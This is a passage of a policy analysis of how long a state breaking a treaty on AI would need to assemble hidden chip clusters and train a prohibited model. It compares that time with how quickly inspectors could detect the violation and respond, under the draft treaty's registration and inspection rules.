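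Splitting 100,000 H100s among five buildings reduces each building's load to 28 megawatts before cooling. In the table, the time for power and cooling at a converted site doubles with each tenfold increase in size. By that rule, power and cooling for 20,000 H100s would take about 2.5 to 5 months, and five crews could convert the buildings at the same time. Including commissioning of the whole cluster, the total is roughly 3 to 8 months instead of 4.5 to 11. This works only if each building has its own sufficient power supply, because buildings that depend on one new substation would all have to wait for it.

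Meta emptied five neighboring data centers that already had power and cooling and made them into one cluster of 129,000 H100s "in a matter of months". The buildings were serving users, and *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Meta had to shut them down without causing noticeable outages. A government could accept the outages. According to VAST Data, Meta moved thousands of racks, designed robots and packaging to speed up the moves, and rebuilt whole networks to connect the buildings. Meta's phrase is consistent with the estimate of 2.5 to 6 months for a prepared site but is too vague to narrow it. The conversion also shows that a state with a large cloud industry may have prepared sites that look like ordinary data centers.

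The drawback is that the network is harder to build. Links between buildings are too long for copper or the cheaper transceivers, so a violator would have to use more single-mode modules or accept a slower network with fewer links. Companies seem willing to accept this drawback. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) argue in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that construction times, permits and limited power are pushing companies to train across several sites. Meta's next large cluster, Prometheus, combines ordinary data-center buildings, tents and rented space nearby.

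A violator could go further and use twenty separate clusters of 5,000 H100s, each needing about 6 megawatts by Scher and Thiergart's estimate. Each would take no longer to assemble than a cluster of 10,000, but training across distant sites would require methods that exchange much less data.

### How newer chips move the thresholds

Power and cooling thresholds depend on megawatts, so they move to larger clusters as chips become more efficient. The first 100,000 H100s at Colossus provided about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 imply about 1,180 at Colossus 2, 1,210 at Microsoft's Atlanta site and 1,240 at Abilene. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which uses Amazon's own chips, provides only about 790, so a newer site isn't always much more efficient.

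If each megawatt powers 1,200 H100-equivalents, 10,000 of them need 8 megawatts instead of 14, and 100,000 need 83 instead of 139. The smaller cluster may then not justify cooling towers. The larger one still needs a high-voltage connection, but many more industrial sites could supply it. Newer switches also simplify the network, since 512-port models can connect 100,000 H100s with two tiers.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the computing speed per watt of leading systems grew 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025. If that continued, efficiency would increase tenfold in about eight years. By around 2032, new chips equal to 100,000 H100s would need only about 14 megawatts, as 10,000 H100s do now. The table's estimates for 10,000 H100s would then be a better guide to such a cluster than those for 100,000, and assembling it at a converted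 site might take 2.5 to 6 months instead of 4.5 to 11.

Gains in chip efficiency would help only a violator who could still obtain new chips, because stockpiled chips keep the efficiency they had when they were made. The gains also reduce power needs only for a fixed amount of computing. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading systems doubled every year despite better chips, so a violator who wanted to match the largest clusters would find it harder over time to get enough power.

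## How much time does the training run add?

The largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s and about four years on 10,000. Assembling 100,000 H100s takes 2.5 to 11 months at a prepared or converted site, so the run would make up roughly 30 to 65% of the breakout time. A violator that aimed for a smaller run, used better methods or built on an existing model might finish much sooner.

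### What other parties gain by stopping a run

Other parties can still keep the violator from getting the finished model until the run ends. After that, as Shavit warned, the violator can copy the weights without being detected.

Stopping a run early achieves more than stopping it late, because the checkpoints saved during training become more capable as the run goes on. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if the finished model would have matched the frontier, a checkpoint from halfway through has used as much computing as a frontier model from about five months earlier, and a checkpoint from a tenth of the way through is about 17 months behind.

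A checkpoint is usually also worse than a finished model with the same amount of training. Near the end of pre-training, the long stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers adjust the weights in smaller steps, which improves the model noticeably. Then comes post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. A violator could do some of this finishing work on a few remaining chips. But it presumably broke the agreement to get a better model than it already had, and a half-trained model may not be better.

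Stopping the cluster doesn't necessarily end the run. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a developer can save a run's state in a checkpoint and resume the run on other hardware. A violator who keeps the latest checkpoint and has enough other chips would lose only time.

### Calculating the length of a run

The length of a run is its total FLOP divided by the FLOP that the cluster actually performs per second:

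**training time = total FLOP ÷ (chips × speed of one chip × utilization)**

With 100,000 H100s, a violator would need about 145 days to match the training run of Grok 4, an xAI model that took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros) to train, according to Epoch AI. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but training uses only a share of that theoretical speed, called utilization. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and finish in 12.5 million seconds. With 10,000, the run takes ten times as long, or about four years.

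A concealed cluster might not reach 40%. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses this figure for a national project with ample money and political support. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for pre-training on H800s, which have slower links than H100s. At those rates, the 145-day run would take 165 to 386 days.

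Meta's largest Llama 3 model provides a check. Epoch AI lists it at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 89 days of training. If all 16,384 H100s worked on it throughout, they averaged about 30% of their theoretical speed, counting time lost to interruptions. At 30%, the example run would take 193 days.

Less precise arithmetic could shorten the run. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and Berg and Ho assume that doubling. Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization would shorten the example run from 145 days to 72. The real saving is smaller because some calculations need more precise numbers.

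### How large frontier runs are

The developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published how much computing power they used for training. Epoch AI notes that developers disclose too little about several models for a direct estimate. In July 2026, Grok 4's was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of.

A New York Times estimate, cited in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026), puts the training run for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at "nearly an octillion" calculations, or just under 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and Jensen Huang said they were from the Grace Blackwell generation, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says the run lasted 90 to 120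 days but names no source. If each GPU counts as 2.5 H100s and utilization was 40%, a run of that size and length would take 0.8 to 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is consistent with the New York Times estimate but only weak confirmation of it, since the newspaper may have started from the same number of chips.

Frontier models don't always use more training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, although it expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more.

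| Total FLOP | Comparable model | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 1.7 years | 61 days | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ | Between GPT-4 and Grok 3 | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |
| 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra, by the press estimate | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

The times assume 40% utilization. They fit an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You, who told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs at least 200,000 GPUs. With 200,000 H100s, the formula gives 145 days.

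The formula covers only the final run, and companies do a lot of computing before it. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai over slightly later periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If a violator had to do as much preparatory work relative to its final run as OpenAI did, a 145-day run and the work before it would take about four years on the same 100,000 chips.

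That is probably far too pessimistic for the violator, which could do much of this work before assembling the cluster, or copy methods that other developers have already tested. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments for this reason. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell whether they were right. Some preparation also has to happen in sequence, such as the trial runs at increasing sizes that Berg and Ho mention. These runs may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than OpenAI expected.

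### How long companies train

Companies with enough chips have mostly kept their large runs to about three months.

| Model | Published | Total FLOP | Days | H100s needed to match this time at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | 6,400 |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 180 | 610 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | 14,500 |
| Mistral Large | 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 104 | 3,100 |
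| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 89 | 12,400 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | 113,000 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 | 590 |

The FLOP and days come from Epoch AI, and many are estimates. The last column is calculated. Grok 3 used 17 times as much computing as GPT-4 but trained for about the same number of days, because xAI used a much larger cluster. The two longest runs, Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0, also used the least computing per day. A violator with a fixed stock of chips is in a similar position, because it can't buy more to keep the run short.

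Run lengths have been increasing on average. Across 38 frontier language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found growth of about 1.4-fold a year.

### Why waiting can beat starting early

Sevilla and colleagues explain why companies shouldn't train for very long. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline. Starting earlier gives it more time to train, but starting later gives it better chips. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of length L that ends at the deadline achieves a total proportional to:

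**L × e^(−gL)**

The factor e^(−gL) accounts for the loss from buying chips L years before the deadline. The total is largest when L = 1/g, so a longer run would do worse than one that started later. With the 2022 estimate of g = 0.281 for hardware alone, the limit is about 3.6 years.

Training methods also improve and budgets grow, and both rates add to g, which makes the longest useful run much shorter. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) updates the calculation with yearly growth of 1.37-fold for hardware, 3-fold for training methods and 3.5-fold for spending. The continuous rates are the natural logarithms of these factors, 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67. The longest useful run is then 1/2.67 years, or about 4.5 months.

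Epoch AI's own update gives 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It leaves out growing budgets because developers can add newly bought chips during a run, which gives them less reason to wait for more money. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues published a formula for a developer who adds chips this way while methods improve. With Rahman's growth rates, the formula gives about 6.3 months.

These limits are rough. The calculation assumes that hardware improves smoothly, but new generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so a developer who waits a few weeks usually gets the same chips. Companies also care about releasing a model before their competitors. Falcon-180B trained for 180 days (about six months), which is longer than Rahman's limit of 4.5 months, though at that time the limit based on Sevilla and colleagues' growth-rate estimates was 6.5 months.

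### Longer runs under an agreement

An agreement that slows progress makes longer training runs worthwhile, because a violator gains less by waiting to start. Rahman assumes that under a strict agreement hardware would improve by 6% a year and methods by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%. The longest useful run would then be 740 days, about two years. The rates draw on correspondence with the draft treaty's authors, but they remain assumptions because no such agreement exists yet.

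| Case | Longest useful run |
|---|---|
| Current progress in hardware, methods and budgets (Rahman) | 4.5 months |
| The same, with chips added during the run (calculated) | 6.3 months |
| Current progress in hardware and methods only (Epoch AI) | 8.6 months |
| Progress slowed by an agreement (Rahman) | 24 months |
| The same, for a violator with a fixed stock of chips (calculated) | 30 months |

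The last row assumes that the violator can't get newer chips or more chips by waiting, so its only reason to delay would be better methods.

The longer a training run can usefully last, the fewer chips a violator needs. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization takes about 106,000 H100s over 4.5 months, but only about 20,000 over 740 days. A successful agreement could therefore make smaller hidden stocks of chips dangerous. But inspectors would have two years to find the running cluster, so a violator who feared discovery might prefer a shorter run with more chips or a lower FLOP target.

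### What shortens the run

Better training methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates of how quickly this happens. Epoch AI estimated that the requirement halves every eight months, which is an almost threefold reduction each year. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues also found about threefold a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold. These estimates roughly agree, but Epoch AI's later estimate of threefold a year has a range of twofold to sixfold.

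If training methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 145 days to train on 100,000 H100s would take 48 days after one year of progress and 16 days after two. On 10,000 H100s, two years of progress would cut the run from four years to about five months. Epoch AI's range for the rate of improvement puts this anywhere from 40 days to a year. If an agreement slowed improvement to 50% a year, the same run would still take 21 months after two years of progress. Slower progress in methods therefore protects an agreement, even though it makes longer runs worthwhile.

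A smaller training run would also add less time. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center of December 2025 could perform more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. One such run takes about six days on 100,000 H100s, so assembling the cluster would take up almost all of the breakout time. Whether the resulting model would be dangerous depends on the training methods as well as the amount of compute. The same amount of compute produces a much more capable model in 2026 than it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

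### Further training of an existing model

A violator may already have a capable model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. A state whose companies trained some of them could skip most pre-training and go straight to further post-training.

Much of this work is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. Its share of the total computing varies widely. DeepSeek reported that post-training for its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, used more than 10% as much computing as pre-training. xAI described reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as being on the same scale as pre-training, which would make it roughly half the total. Developers rarely publish the split, so neither figure is a reliable guide to closed models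 in 2026.

Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating its attempts. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. If a violator starts from an existing model and adds reinforcement learning equal to 10% of the example's FLOP, 100,000 H100s need 58 days at 10% utilization, compared with 145 days for the full run at 40%. If the added training equals half of the example's FLOP, it takes 289 days, twice as long as the full run.

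An existing model therefore shortens the run only if the violator needs modest further training. But a cautious inspector should plan for that case, because nobody knows how much further training would turn a permitted model into a prohibited one. Assembly may also take less time, since separate groups of chips can generate attempts with little communication between them.

### Training across dispersed sites

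A violator could also try to avoid some of the assembly time by training across many smaller sites. Companies already combine large data centers to train a single model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples of models trained across several clusters. But those companies could choose sites with fast links between them.

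Widely scattered sites have to use training methods that exchange much less data, which makes each FLOP less useful. Rahman estimates that the loss generally grows as developers divide the work among more sites, though experiments have tested these methods only at much smaller scales than a frontier run. A method that loses half the value of the computing would double the training time, so the 145-day example would take 290 days, almost five months longer. Using clusters of 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000 at converted sites saves about two to five months of assembly, so at that loss of efficiency the violator would finish no sooner.

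Dispersed training may appeal more to a violator who can't find one large site, or who thinks small sites are harder to detect. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a violator would be very unlikely to keep such an operation secret under the draft treaty. MIRI is the research institute behind that treaty, and it has proposed a stricter definition of the clusters that states must register. MIRI expects technicians to visit every site for setup and maintenance, and any of them could report the project. Inspectors who found one site might also trace the others. The argument seems right for a very large number of sites, but it applies less to a state that needs only a few and already employs trusted staff at each.

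## Does the total delay leave time to detect and respond?

Whether there is time to detect and respond depends mostly on whether the violator has to build a new site. With 100,000 H100s at a new site, even the fastest plausible violator needs about 17 months to finish a large training run, so other parties would probably have time to find the site and act. At a prepared site, the same violator needs just over seven months. That is enough time to respond only if convincing evidence arrives within five months and governments then act about as fast as arms-control procedures allow. A violator who uses 10,000 H100s to extend an existing model could finish in three months, before almost any response.

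### From first suspicion to a countermeasure

Detection usually starts with a suspicion, perhaps from a gap in a state's chip records, unexplained construction or a tip from an employee. Convincing evidence may take months longer, because a satellite image may show that a building is a data center but not what its chips are computing.

The response then has four steps: other governments confirm the evidence, inspectors visit the site, governments decide what to do, and the countermeasure takes effect. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification that similarly separated collecting information, judging how much the cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time.

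Nuclear inspectors work in much the same way. According to Baker, the IAEA identifies suspicious sites from its own limited information and from tips that national intelligence agencies choose to give it. It investigates such sites much more often in states with an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that makes these visits politically easier. The strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, but they have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations.

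The 2015 Iran deal put time limits on two of the four steps. If the IAEA asked to visit an undeclared site, it had 14 days to agree on terms with Iran. After that, a commission of the deal's parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply, for a total of 24 days. To restore United Nations sanctions, a complaint first went through a dispute process of up to 35 days. Sanctions then returned 30 days after a party notified the Security Council, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council in late August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

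Inspectors can wait much longer than 24 days for access. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared locations in Iran under a procedure without the 24-day limit. Its inspectors reached the first one about seven months later. The agency was investigating activities from many years earlier, so the case was less urgent than a training run in progress.

An agreement could keep a refusal from causing such a delay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the parties could presume a violation if a state doesn't cooperate, as in nuclear nonproliferation. To prevent abuse, it also suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement, but this could slow the decision.

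| Step of the response | Fast (months) | Slow (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 0.5 | 2 | Assumption |
| Inspection | 0.8 | 7 | Limit in the Iran deal; IAEA request of 2020 |
| Political decision | 1 | 2 | Sanctions procedure in the Iran deal |
| Effect | 0.2 | 1 | Assumption |
| Total | 2.5 | 12 | |

Sanctions don't stop a running cluster, so the last row assumes a countermeasure that either stops the run or offsets its result. The fast total is close to the best case for other parties, because it assumes that every government is ready to act and none disputes the evidence.

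A domestic case can take months to settle even when the company isn't hiding the site and nobody needs another government's consent to act. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that photographs from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site by April 2025, although xAI had received permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones.

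### What other parties can find at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that other parties could find most unconcealed sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they think a site of 100,000 would be hard to conceal.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Site that nobody conceals | Concealed site | Data centers of at least this power worldwide |
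|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to conceal, but possible | No estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Possible | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to distinguish from other buildings | Harder still to find | 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Not distinguishable from outside | Not distinguishable from outside | 10,000–30,000 |

The last column gives a rough idea of how many places inspectors might have to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten took or inferred its numbers from a 2023 industry survey. The figures cover only known types of data center, so the real number of candidate buildings is larger.

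The threshold of 10,000 comes from one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that judges whether a building is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below that size. Those four had 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Four misses are also too few to measure a detection rate, because a program that recognized half of all small data centers would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

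Recognizing a data center is also easier than finding one. The test's success rate doesn't show how many other buildings the program would wrongly flag. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 large buildings, for example, analysts would have 1,000 false leads to check. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure relies on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

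The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious about satellites. It finds that publicly available images are better for following construction than for finding data centers or watching ones that already operate. In one of its examples, an image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards at the site of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, more than five months before the company announced the project. Later images contradicted the company's claim that the steel structures were complete. But the analyst already knew where to look, so the example shows how early evidence can exist, not how early someone would notice it.

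A site's power probably matters more for detection than its number of chips. Ten megawatts can power about 5,700 H100s, or newer chips equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s.

### How many chips can researchers trace?

A gap in chip records could raise suspicion before anyone finds a site. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to an owner, which is 78% of its world total. Tracing them is easier because five American companies owned 71% of all AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

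Most of the other 4.5 million chips are not hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China, without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to other owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies and government-backed projects among these other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could reduce the number of chips without a known owner to around a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

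The true limit could be higher because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not count chips smuggled into China or record which country the chips it does count are in. A government could also take chips from a company known to own them, so tracing a chip to its owner helps inspectors only if they can later check that the owner still has it.

Researchers have traced fewer chips to a particular site. Koopmanschap and Barten put the share at 15%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a newer estimate of 45% (range 30 to 78%) as of November 6, 2026, but it covers computing capacity rather than chips, so the two figures may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share of capacity at 44% in September, so it has hardly changed even though Epoch AI has kept adding sites.

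By late November, the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment, an average of 157 megawatts per site. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has only 14 megawatts. Epoch AI warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together contain a lot of computing power.

For smaller sites, the best evidence may come from people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate ways of verifying an agreement, and satellite images only as a supplement. Governments could introduce these three methods with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. Installing 100,000 H100s within a few months takes a few hundred technicians, while installing 10,000 might take a few dozen.

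### Gan's shrinking response window

The time to respond may also shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan models two countries that pause AI development when one of them, the leader, is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has until the follower catches up to discover this and restart its own program.

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's methods. This learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the speed of the follower's own research is constant, the result is:

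**catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

Here δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, and u is the initial speed of learning divided by the speed of the follower's own research. With δ = 0.132 and u = 3.9, the follower catches up in 12 months, twice the leader's original lead.

In the full model, computing power doubles every six months even during the pause, and the follower's research capacity doubles every year. The gap between the two countries stays the same, but a follower that cheats later has more chips and catches up sooner.

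| Months since the pause began | Gan's response window (months) | With 2.5 months of assembly added (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 13.8 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 12.1 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 7.7 |

At month 18.9, the window passes 6.89 months, the critical value below which monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. This value depends on costs and benefits rather than on technology. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 if they race openly. If the leader catches the cheating in time, the race resumes. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. A shorter window requires more monitoring to reach 32%.

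The payoffs and costs are illustrative, and the critical date is sensitive to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8 instead of month 18.9, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start at all. Gan's main example also assumes that the leader restarts as soon as it discovers the violation. A one-month delay would move the critical date to month 14.8, and a two-month delay would move it to month 10.9. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start of the pause, and the agreement would fail from the beginning.

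Gan also assumes that the leader loses its position as soon as the follower overtakes it. In the same simulation, a leader that waits out the whole 36-month pause still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. A violation is therefore less decisive than the critical date suggests, unless a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

The critical date is too reassuring in another respect, because Gan's standard is much weaker than the warning test. A 32% chance of detection may be enough to discourage cheating, but a government that cheats anyway still escapes detection 68% of the time. A 90% chance of catching it within 12 months would require more than three times as much monitoring as the two countries are willing to pay for.

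In the model, the violator resumes research at once, without any physical assembly, on computing capacity that is ready to use and grows steadily. This fits a state that misuses a declared cluster, but not one with chips in a warehouse. The last column of the table adds 2.5 months, the shortest assembly time for 100,000 H100s at a prepared site, and uses the catch-up time that applies once assembly is complete. These changes move the critical date from month 18.9 to about month 28.

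A hidden stock may not grow during the pause either, because an agreement would probably track newly made chips. That would remove the main reason the window shrinks, although better training methods could still shorten it. Gan's calculation is therefore most relevant to long pauses in which the parties keep installing chips, such as the one the AI Futures Project proposes in Plan A.

### Three cases

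The warning test subtracts the response time from the breakout time. The result is the longest detection time that still lets a countermeasure take effect before training ends. The two cases with 100,000 H100s assume a training run the size of Grok 4's, which takes that many chips 145 days (4.8 months). The third case assumes further training of an existing model, using 1% as many FLOP. This takes 10,000 H100s about 58 days (1.9 months) at 10% utilization.

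| Case | Assembly | Breakout time | Longest detection time, fast response | Longest detection time, slow response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, new site | 12–36 | 16.8–40.8 | 14.3–38.3 | 4.8–28.8 |
| 100,000 H100s, prepared site | 2.5–6 | 7.3–10.8 | 4.8–8.3 | None |
| 10,000 H100s, prepared site, existing model | 1–3 | 2.9–4.9 | 0.4–2.4 | None |

All times are in months, and "none" means the countermeasure would come too late even if other parties had convincing evidence on the first day. A cautious inspector would rely on the lower figures.

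Building a new site would probably leave enough time to detect and respond. Analysts would get about a year of images from the construction of a 175-megawatt site, which satellites are good at tracking. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures for individual sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is accurate enough to distinguish a site for 100,000 H100s from one for 10,000. The images wouldn't show which chips were inside, but an undeclared data center of that size would be a strong reason to demand an inspection. The main danger is a slow response. In that case, the other parties would need convincing evidence within five months of the start of construction.

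It is much less clear that there would be enough time with the prepared site. The building already exists, so satellite images would help less, and the evidence would have to come mainly from people, chip records or intelligence. If the chance of detection is the same every month, a 90% chance of detection within 4.8 months requires an average detection time of about two months. Under the most intensive monitoring that the countries in Gan's example would accept, the average is 18 months, which gives a 23% chance of detection within 4.8 months. Gan's figures don't describe any real inspectorate, but the comparison suggests that monitoring good enough to deter a violation could still be too slow to stop one.

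The prohibited run could also be much smaller than Grok 4's. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed limits on total training compute ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization would exceed the lowest limit in seven hours and the highest in 289 days. Under the lowest limit, almost all the time before a violation would be spent assembling the cluster.

In the third case, the others have time to respond only if they find evidence almost immediately. Against the fastest violator, they have about 12 days to find it, even if they respond quickly. They would have at least 1.9 months if the violator used a converted site, but that is still very little time to find a cluster near the limit of what satellites can detect.

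The third case also depends heavily on how much further training the violator needs. If it needed 10% of Grok 4's FLOP instead of 1%, the run would take 19 months on 10,000 H100s, and the other parties would have at least 17 months to find it. The draft treaty sets a strict limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training, which the cluster would pass after about 28 hours.

### When the clock starts

The three cases start at the decision to assemble the chips. Counting from another event changes the time available for detection, as the next table shows for the fastest violator and a fast response. The table assumes that the state diverted the chips two years before assembly, and that the large prepared site took 12 months to build and the small one took four.

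| Longest detection time (months), counted from | 100,000 H100s, new site | 100,000 H100s, prepared site | 10,000 H100s, existing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion of the chips | 38.3 | 28.8 | 24.4 |
| Start of construction | 14.3 | 16.8 | 4.4 |
| Decision to assemble | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| Power-on of the full cluster | 2.8 | 2.8 | None |

Counting the delay from diversion adds two years of storage, which help other parties only if they have a realistic chance of noticing the missing chips during that time. If the monthly chance of finding evidence were the same throughout as in Gan's example, the probability of finding it in time at the large prepared site would rise from 23% to 80%. But stored chips use no power and need few staff, so the monthly chance is probably lower before assembly than during it.

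For the prepared site, it is more useful to measure the delay from construction, when the site is easiest to observe. The others could get up to a year's notice before the first concealed chip arrived from images of a large new data center, but only if they treated the building itself as suspicious. A state could say the site was for ordinary cloud computing, which might be true for years.

Power-on is the worst time to start looking for a concealed cluster, because only commissioning and training remain, and the evidence visible from outside the building is the same whether the chips are doing permitted or prohibited work. Parties who could detect only running clusters would have 2.8 months to obtain convincing evidence about 100,000 H100s at either type of site, and would already be too late to stop the smaller cluster.

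## Which rules would lengthen the assembly delay?

A limit on empty data-center capacity would probably delay a violator with hidden chips the most. It would add two to five months if the violator then had to convert a factory, and at least 9.5 months if it had to build a new site. Most other proposals work only on chips that a state has declared. Taking apart a declared cluster that is already running can create a delay of months, because the cluster would otherwise need no assembly, but it has no effect on 100,000 chips missing from the declaration. Baker and colleagues treat checking what declared chips do as a separate problem from checking that nobody has undeclared ones.

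### The draft treaty's rules

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make states register any set of AI chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in the same place count even if they aren't networked, so the rule covers warehouses. Within 120 days, each state would have to list these chips and move them into declared facilities that inspectors monitor. According to an appendix, monitoring is expected to begin on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents and by day 100 for those above 100. Finding the smallest clusters could take two years.

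The threshold of 16 is tied to the treaty's training limits. The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By its estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, while 100,000 H100s would pass the upper limit in under three hours.

Registration and consolidation reduce the number of chips a state can hide, but they don't slow the assembly of the chips it does hide. They also make an undeclared stock a violation in itself, so inspectors who find one don't have to prove what its owner planned to do with it. The training limits also help indirectly, by keeping permitted models weaker. This gives a violator a worse starting point if it wants to extend an existing model, which is the case with the shortest breakout time.

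When inspectors can't tell what declared chips are computing, the treaty would require operators to switch them off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This prevents all permitted use of the chips but adds little to the assembly delay. If the servers stay connected, an operator could restart them within hours and would probably need one to four weeks to retest them.

Other clauses would speed up the response. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a call for a "challenge inspection", compared with 24 days in the Iran deal. That would cut the fast response from 2.5 months to about 1.7. But every member of a council, initially the United States and China, must consent to the call, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A state that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its registered clusters during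 that time, but a violator would have no reason to give notice.

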